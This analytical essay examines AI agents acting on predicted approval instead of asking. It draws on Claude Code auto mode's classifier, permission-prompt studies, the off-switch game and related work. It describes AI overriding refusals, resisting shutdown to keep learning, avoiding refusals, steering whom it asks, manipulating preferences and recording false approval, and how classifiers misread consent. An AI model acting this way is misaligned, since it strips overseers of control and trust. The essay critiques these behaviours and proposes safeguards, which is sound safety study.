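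When the researchers kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent. But these covered just 25.9 per cent of the requests, so users would have had to answer the other three-quarters themselves. Leaving uncertain cases to the user is sensible, but it saves less work than one might expect from the accuracy alone. The system did best where people hardly differ. It was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, which nearly everyone is happy to share, but right only 59.1 per cent of the time about payment details, although its errors there were mostly predictions that the user would refuse.

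The system's score of 85.1 per cent also covers only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out every answer in which someone wanted to be asked again. On average, participants chose "always" for about 34 per cent of items and "never" for about 11 per cent, so the researchers left out more than half of their answers. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" gives permission for one occasion and declines to let the assistant assume it for the next.

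It isn't obvious that the system should reproduce even those answers. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it nearly four times out of five. A system that predicts such people perfectly will share the data too, although they might well have refused if they had known the task didn't need it.

### How auto mode reads a permission

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software on a user's computer. In its original form, it asks the user for approval before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, makes most of these decisions instead, blocking actions it judges should not go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans have started in auto mode since 14 August unless the user or an administrator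 had chosen otherwise. The figures that follow come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since reading changes nothing and users can review the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first runs a quick filter and then reviews any flagged actions by reasoning step by step. If it blocks an action, Claude has to find a safer way of doing the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to decide.

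The classifier treats anything Claude chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks Claude to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program), that doesn't authorise Claude to delete a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude looked through the jobs running on a group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this too, because the user may have meant a different job and the one Claude picked could belong to someone else.

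Under the same rule, the council's request to keep the city supplied wouldn't be enough to let the AI in the water plan use the idle main, because the AI chose that method itself.

This rule is stricter than the law of agency, which lets an agent choose a courier. But the classifier checks whether the action falls under one of more than twenty kinds of risky behaviour, and whether an exception covers it, before assessing what the user intended. So the rule matters mainly when Claude's own choice could do damage.

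The classifier also doesn't see Claude's explanations, because Claude might use them to argue that the user had implicitly approved something. It sees the user's messages and the actions Claude wants to take. When Anthropic tried including Claude's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went too far.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed about nine of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's approval too broadly. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to a program. This gives some permission but doesn't mention overwriting the history of the code. In other cases, the classifier treated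 the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one.

The quick filter alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of these actions. But it also flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones in a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would have interrupted users constantly. The step-by-step reasoning cut these false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The reasoning therefore made the classifier more likely to conclude that the user had agreed, sometimes when the user had not.

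Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. It concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for users who read every request carefully, but it also has evidence that few users do.

### Ninety-seven per cent accurate and useless

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A system built to predict those clicks could reach 97 per cent accuracy by predicting yes every time, but it would be useless because it would never block an action.

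Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. To find out what people do with unsafe commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

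The published totals are enough to work out how often the classifier and the testers agreed.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

The classifier and the testers gave the same answer on only 247 of the 1,053 commands, or 23.5 per cent. The classifier is therefore far worse at predicting the testers' clicks than a rule that predicts yes every time, which would have been right for 910 commands, or 86.4 per cent. But presumably almost nobody who understood these commands would want to run them on a real project, so the classifier is much better at predicting informed approval. If a developer retrained it to match people's clicks, it would predict those clicks better but protect people less.

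The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Real users might be more careful because they have something to lose, or less careful because nobody is watching. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm, and 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the pattern holds in real work, though people may use auto mode and manual approval for different jobs.

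A system that predicts approval can be highly accurate and still let every dangerous command run, even when accuracy is measured against what an informed user would decide. Suppose that ten commands in every thousand are dangerous and an informed user would refuse only those ten. Predicting yes every time is then 99 per cent accurate. The error rates from Anthropic's separate tests suggest that a classifier would stop about nine of the ten and wrongly block about four harmless commands, which would make it about 99.5 per cent accurate. That is only half a percentage point higher, but the classifier cuts the number of dangerous commands that run from ten to about one.

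The users who approve nearly every prompt reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may only want Claude to do the job differently. But people evidently have opinions about whole plans that their answers to single commands don't reveal. If the council's engineers had to approve several hundred valve movements separately, they might well approve 97 per cent of them, and the AI would learn very little from this about whether they wanted to empty the reservoir.

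Some of the clicks may also come from tiredness. *Let the Agent Do It?* includes a survey of 107 software practitioners on how they handle permission requests. Of these, 20.6 per cent said they approve by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system trained on that interviewee's clicks would learn that he agrees to everything, when he may just want the prompts to stop.

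### Making the approval better

Developers could instead try to improve the approvals people actually give, for example by having users write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks required. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the actions a model referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

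The people who wrote rules stopped 39.6 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for those who reviewed everything and 53.9 per cent for those who had the model's help. The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. When the assistant did ask, people usually agreed. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, users had approved 133 at the time.

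These people didn't necessarily all choose badly. Yan counted an action as excessive if the tasks didn't call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. For example, ringing the airport to confirm a flight counted as excessive, but all 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked about it agreed, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Reading private messages and buying a lounge pass are more troubling, but someone who knowingly says yes to a lounge pass has given actual consent to it.

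Participants also contradicted themselves, which is a harder problem. Before the simulated day began, they had said what they would want in particular cases. The assistant asked rule-writers 56 times about excessive actions they had earlier answered "never" to, and 24 times they now said yes. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked yes without much thought. An agent that ignored every "never" because it expected a yes would have been wrong in the other 32 cases. In the 24 cases, it would have predicted the click correctly but would still have had to explain why the click counted for more than the earlier answer.

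Showing people what an action would lead to worked better. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent builds a file called report.csv from the full invoices and later makes a harmless-sounding request to send it to the auditor. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and recorded the share of requests the volunteers approved on each.

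| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. After statistical adjustment, arranging those facts around the consequence could have had an effect anywhere from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. Where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. The water plan, with its several hundred connected valve movements, is more like these cases than like the invoices.

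Better screens also take longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the consequence screen. For someone who gets a hundred prompts a day, that would add about 28 minutes, and tired people might stop reading the better screen too. It would make more sense to show it only for the few actions that matter, which a classifier could help identify.

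The same results are a problem for predicting approval instead of asking for it. A system trained on people's answers to the short description would predict that they approve more than half of these unsafe requests, while one trained on their answers to the consequence screen would predict that they refuse about three-quarters. Each could predict its own set of answers very accurately, but only the second would come close to predicting what people approve when they understand the consequences. To train that system, developers would first have to show people the consequences and ask them.

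## How the prediction can replace the person

An AI that can predict what its principals would say needs some reason to ask them anyway. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a mathematical one in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much it is worth to the human it works for, who does know. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

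The robot cares only about what is good for the human. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the probability-weighted average of U's possible values. If it asks her and she always judges correctly, she stops every harmful action and allows every good one, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than what the robot can expect from deciding alone.

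Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the water plan is worth +10 to the city and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −50. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the councillors would approve the plan if it was good and reject it if it wasn't. So the AI should ask, even though it is 90 per cent sure they would approve.

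If the AI is 99 per cent sure, acting is worth 9.4 and asking 9.9. The difference is now only 0.5, which the inconvenience of getting the councillors to an emergency meeting could easily outweigh. As the AI's confidence rises, smaller and smaller inconveniences are enough to make it stop asking.

In this game, the human's answer matters only as evidence about U, in the sense used earlier, and her permission has no weight of its own. A designer could add a penalty for acting without permission, but an AI would still act if it expected its plan to do enough good to outweigh the penalty.

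### When the people asked may be wrong

The argument for acting on predicted approval began with the point that the councillors won't always judge correctly. Suppose they give the right answer with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 10 × *q* − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − *q*), or 14*q* − 5. If they are right three times in four, asking is worth 5.5, and the AI should still ask. But if *q* is below about 0.64, asking is worth less than the 4 expected from going ahead without asking, so the AI does better to go ahead, by its own estimate.

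The more confident the AI is, the better the councillors have to be.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting unasked | Value of asking people who are always right | How often people must be right for asking to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 64% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 99.5% |

According to Premise 1, the councillors can't grasp the plan's consequences. In this game, that alone can remove the AI's reason to ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They are right about the toddler, but in the game a councillor differs from a toddler only in how often each is wrong, and a councillor faced with several hundred valve movements might not do much better.

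An AI that still asks, but decides for itself what to do with the answer, would start ignoring refusals at the same point. If councillors who are right 60 per cent of the time judged 90 good plans and 10 bad ones, they would reject 36 of the good plans and 6 of the bad ones. With a gain of 10 from each good plan and a loss of 50 from each bad one, the AI would gain 360 and lose 300 by overriding all 42 refusals.

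People's overall accuracy can be misleading, as it was with permission prompts. Councillors who approve everything would judge 90 of these plans correctly, but asking them is worth no more than acting without asking. Councillors who reject 30 per cent of the good plans and all of the bad ones would judge only 73 correctly, but asking them is worth 6.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error but assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If that is true of the councillors, the AI may have good reason to ask them even if they often reject good plans. It is less likely to be true if the worst danger is hidden in how forty valves interact.

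Now suppose the AI's probabilities are wrong. It believes 99 per cent of such plans are good, but only 90 per cent are, and holding a meeting subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. The AI calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and asking 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 4, and asking would have been worth 8 if the councillors always judged correctly. If only 80 per cent of the plans are good, acting is worth −2 and asking 7.

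The AI can also underestimate how often the councillors are right. If it thinks they are right 60 per cent of the time and the true figure is 95 per cent, it settles for 4 when asking would have been worth 8.3. Because it has stopped asking, it is unlikely to discover the mistake.

### A good model of the wrong thing

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to work out what she wants and does what best serves that. The paper proves that if the second robot has a correct model and uses the evidence as well as possible, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best and would act the same way if she said nothing.

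This result depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some of those things. These robots disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations were more obedient and still did better than the robot that simply obeyed.

One reason is that such an AI never follows an order that its model can't explain. Suppose its model assumes that the councillors could care only about how much water a plan saves. The AI offers them three plans, which save a little, a moderate amount and a lot. They choose the middle one because it is the only one their engineers can check by six. Under the model, people who want to save water would choose the plan that saves the most, and people who don't would choose the one that saves the least, so the AI treats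 a sensible order as a mistake.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its standard models of human behaviour are wrong for most applications, and a wrong model can produce large errors about what someone wants. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

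*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how much damage a single programming error can do. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone has reversed a sign in the AI's program, so that it calculates a gain where there may be a large loss. In half of those cases the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so she should expect a net loss from using the AI, whatever orders she gives. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the AI calculates that she is wrong to press it. If the AI has to stop when told to, she can expect to gain 0.9.

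### When the AI has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an important limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. The Arbital essay *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the research group of Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game.

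An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because they know something it doesn't. But it would do better to observe them until it had learned what they know, and then act. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from their attempts to stop it. An AI that foresees this may resist being stopped now, so that it can finish learning and act later.

If the AI ends up with the right idea of what people want, this may not matter much. But if it draws the wrong conclusions from good evidence, more evidence only makes it more confident in them. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has some reason to ask us about colours, but none to ask whether we want paperclips.

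Designers can't preserve the AI's deference by keeping it uncertain forever. It has a reason to defer to people only while it can learn from how they behave, and eventually it will have learned all it can. The Arbital essay suggests that we need an AI that treats people's attempt to stop it as a sign that its reasoning would go wrong even after taking that attempt into account. This is a strange thing for an AI to believe about itself, and the essay leaves open how to build one that does.

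Human assistants can also learn to predict someone's decisions without taking them over. A secretary who has worked for someone for twenty years may know which invitations he will accept, but she still puts them on his desk because the decision is his, and that reason doesn't weaken as she gets to know him better. An AI that asks only to learn has no such reason to keep asking, and after ten years of the council's votes it may think it has little left to learn.

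### Approval that the AI helped to produce

An AI that talks to its principals can also make its predictions come true by changing what they think. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. She gets 10 points for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If she knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can get the higher score by asking her mother. She seems to be taking advice, but she determined what the advice would be by choosing whom to ask. The AI could likewise choose the answer it gets by taking its plan to the finance committee instead of the public health committee.

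They also ran a simulation in which an agent could tell that both parents would say "doctor". But until the agent asked one of them, its scoring rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. It could expect 4.9 points by going straight for the banker's money and at most 1 by asking first, so it didn't ask. Similarly, an AI that must obey the council's refusals but may act if it hears nothing has a reason not to ring the councillors if it expects them to say no.

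Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the agent's goal to something it can't affect. An agent told to follow the instructions someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't change what was written, but one told to follow whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now can write the instructions itself. You could also tell the agent to follow what people would have written if they had never switched it on. This removes the incentive to interfere, but it is hard to apply to the water plan, because nobody on the council would have heard of the plan without the AI. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that if people can modify what an agent is learning while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer the process.

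*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and by his present standards the first conspiracy video is worth −100. But watching it changes his standards, and by his new ones each later video is worth +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it expects to show him at least three videos. If it counts only what he thinks at the end, one video is enough. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final approval gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

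They see a similar incentive in the usual way of training language models, in which people read answers and then compare them. A model can do well by flattering its readers or by leaving out information that would have led them to rate it lower.

Judging everything by people's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will try to keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find problems with all of them. They propose that an AI's behaviour should be better than inaction by the standards of every version of the person that it could bring about. This would rule out converting Bob, because his present self objects. The water plan would need approval from the councillors as they were before the AI's briefing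 as well as after it. But in many cases no action meets this standard, so the AI would do nothing.

An AI can't avoid all influence on people, and it shouldn't try to. When it tells Ruth that contractors have relined the main, it changes her vote by correcting a mistake. If it shows her the dialysis clinic first because it predicts that this order will get a yes, everything she learns may be true, but her approval is partly the AI's work. One useful test is whether she would still accept the result if she knew how the AI had chosen what to show her.

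### Being glad afterwards

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before it arose with AI. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who objected to hypothetical contracts) described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later recognise that the parents were right. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed the idea into a theory of when people may coerce someone for that person's own good. Her theory is based on consent, which the person may give before or after the interference.

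Someone who acts on a prediction that others will later approve may be able to influence whether they do. Parents who raise a child to be grateful for strictness will probably get that gratitude, however strict they were. An AI could secure approval even more reliably if it both rerouted a water supply and wrote the report telling everyone how well the change went.

Chwang counts the charge that subsequent consent would license mind control among the four most serious objections to it. He generally tries to show that such objections apply equally to consent given beforehand. This seems right in principle, since consent that someone has brainwashed you into giving is worthless whether you give it before or after the act. But the timing makes a practical difference. The council can form a view before it lets the AI do anything, and an independent expert can check how the council was informed.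 Once the AI has acted, any councillor asked about the result will already have lived with it.

Chwang also argues that being glad something happened isn't the same as consenting to it. In an example he takes from Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks a man out, which makes him miss a plane that then explodes. He may be very glad to have missed the flight and still demand compensation from the gang. Chwang takes consenting afterwards to mean not minding what was done, in the sense of giving up any such claim. Similarly, Ruth could be relieved that the water plan worked without consenting to the plan.

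### The refusal that never counts

Suppose the council hears the AI's summary and votes no. The AI has predicted that the councillors would approve if they understood, so it concludes that they haven't understood. It explains the plan again, and they vote no again. If it takes every yes as a sign of understanding and every no as confusion, the votes can never show that its prediction was wrong.

An AI can reach this position without dishonesty if it assumes that everyone who refuses is making the same mistake. The councillors were right 60 per cent of the time, and the AI gained by overriding their refusal. Suppose it also asks the engineers, who are equally reliable but make different mistakes. If both groups refuse, there is a 20 per cent chance that the plan is bad, its expected value is −2, and the AI should drop it. But if the AI thinks the engineers refuse for the same reason as the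 councillors, their refusal won't change its estimate. If it assumes the same of everyone in the city, it could ask them all and learn no more than it did from the councillors.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes how political thinkers have arrived at a similar position. They divide a person into a "real" self, which is rational and knows its true purposes, and an everyday self with passing desires. They then claim to know what the real self wants. This lets them ignore what people say and even force them to obey, while claiming to act on their behalf. According to TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin's Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin also discusses the related idea that the better educated and more rational may use compulsion to make everyone else rational.

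Berlin accepts that coercing someone for his own good may sometimes benefit him. He objects to the further claim that the person has willed it without knowing and so isn't being coerced. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

The AI in the water plan does the same if it empties the reservoir after the council refuses and records that the council approved. If it recorded that it had overruled the council to prevent a shortage, it would still have taken the decision away, but people could see that it had and judge whether the shortage was serious enough to justify it. Berlin's objection applies even though the AI may have much better evidence about the councillors than his rulers had about their subjects. Even a perfect prediction of what people would choose after some idealisation isn't a report of what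 they have chosen.

The city can test whether an AI treats refusals like this by asking it, before the vote, what kind of refusal would show that its prediction was wrong. The AI might say that it would accept a no from councillors who could correctly explain what the plan would do to the reservoir and the lead pipes. If it can't describe any refusal it would accept, the city will know that voting is pointless.

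### When approval is only a habit

A model's prediction can be a better guide to what people want than what they say. Someone who approves every request without reading it has hardly taken part in the decision. The classifier in auto mode, for example, probably came closer to what the testers wanted than their own clicks did. Milli and colleagues similarly argue that a car should not obey a child passenger who accidentally switches it to manual driving.

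A council can also fall into the habit of approving whatever officials propose. Suppose it has done so for ten years, usually late at night. An AI that has also studied the councillors' speeches, questions and letters to residents might understand their priorities better than it could from their votes alone. It might also represent the residents better than those votes do. If officials propose shutting off the east side's water for a week and the council approves it without scrutiny, the AI gives useful advice by predicting that an informed council would be horrified.

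But the AI can give this advice without overriding anyone. It can delay the shut-off for an hour, wake the chairwoman, and ask whether the council really meant to cut off the hospital. Likewise, if someone has said no and the AI predicts they would say yes, the prediction gives it only a reason to check with them.

This doesn't settle every case. Pausing is sometimes dangerous, and a council that always approves proposals without scrutiny may ignore the AI's warning too. In that case, the council might reasonably decide to let the AI block certain kinds of proposal until a second vote the next morning. It would be using the model to correct a habit it knows it has, much as Enoch leaves his chocolate in the department office.

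### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a rule that the AI obeys a refusal, however confident it is that the councillors would change their minds. Suppose again that the AI thinks 90 per cent of such plans are good and the councillors are right 60 per cent of the time. If its figures are correct, asking and obeying the answer is worth 3.4 per plan and acting unasked is worth 4, so the rule lowers the expected value by 0.6. If only 80 per cent of the plans are good, asking is worth 0.8 and acting unasked is worth −2, so the rule raises it by 2.8. The rule therefore does better on average if there is more than about an 18 per cent chance that the true share of good plans is 80 per cent rather than 90.

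The rule also fits the ordinary view of the man on the unstable bridge. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if he condemns the interference afterwards, it was still not wrong to have stopped him, but it would be wrong to interfere any further. Stopping him was justified only as long as nobody knew that he would object. Once the council has voted no, the AI knows that the council objects, so this justification no longer applies.

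But an AI that has to obey refusals has a reason to avoid receiving them. In one of Carey's examples, a faulty AI takes a route on which the human never gets the chance to stop it. He considers compensating the AI for being stopped by giving it the reward it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the off switch would leave the AI slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the AI even slightly better off. For the water plan, it would be simpler to count silence as a no for any action the AI can't undo, so that it would gain nothing by failing to ring.

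Carey also argues that whatever enforces a stop should be small and separate from the rest of the system, so that people can verify its code and rely on it even if the AI's model of their preferences is badly wrong. In the city's case, this might be a lock on the reservoir's valves that opens only when the clerk enters the result of a vote. The lock would work without any information about the councillors, but an AI could still talk them into voting yes, so someone other than the AI should have the chance to brief them.

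Another safeguard is to separate the system that predicts approval from the one that makes plans. A planner that can see the predictions will look for plans that score well. If the predictor badly overrates one plan in a hundred and the planner tries a thousand, about ten will be badly overrated, and the highest-scoring plan may well be one of them. The predictor should therefore score only the finished plan, without access to the planner's arguments for it. Separation helps less if both systems learned from the same meeting minutes, because they may have the same gaps.

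The city should also record each prediction before anyone votes, so that it can compare the predictions with informed votes, as described earlier. Milli and colleagues tested a version of this in which a robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether it would have predicted them, and keeps obeying if it predicts them badly. The check helped robots whose models left something out and did no harm to the others.

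Carey points out that a robot that marks its own predictions can still misjudge their accuracy. Suppose the AI's software has only one label for opening the idle main, whether or not engineers have flushed it first. The council always orders them to flush it before opening it. The AI records its prediction, "open the main", as correct every time, and on its first day in charge it opens the main without flushing it. So people should compare what the AI would have done with what the council wanted, rather than rely on the labels in its log.

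The city would need a fair number of comparisons to test the AI's stated error rate. If that rate is one plan in a hundred but the real rate is one in ten, the AI has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting thirty in a row right, so thirty checks would probably expose that much overconfidence. To support the stated rate of one in a hundred, the city would need about 300 checks without a mistake, and few councils face 300 decisions like this one.

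The AI should also start with reversible steps. It could run water through the idle main into a drain and test the water for lead before connecting anyone's house. It could change the dosing in one district for a day. These steps would provide information that neither the AI nor the council has, and they would leave the council free to say no afterwards. The AI would still need permission for them, but the councillors can understand a request to flush a pipe much more easily than a nine-day plan.

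Small steps can add up, however. If the AI releases a little water from the reservoir each day, the council can stop it on any day but can't recover the water already released. Each release also changes the choice the council faces. If the AI asks after a week whether to continue, when the reservoir is half empty and the old main is carrying water to three districts, the councillors may well say yes because stopping halfway now looks worse than finishing, even though they would have refused the whole plan on the first day. To prevent this, they should decide at the start how much water the AI may release in total before it has to ask them again.
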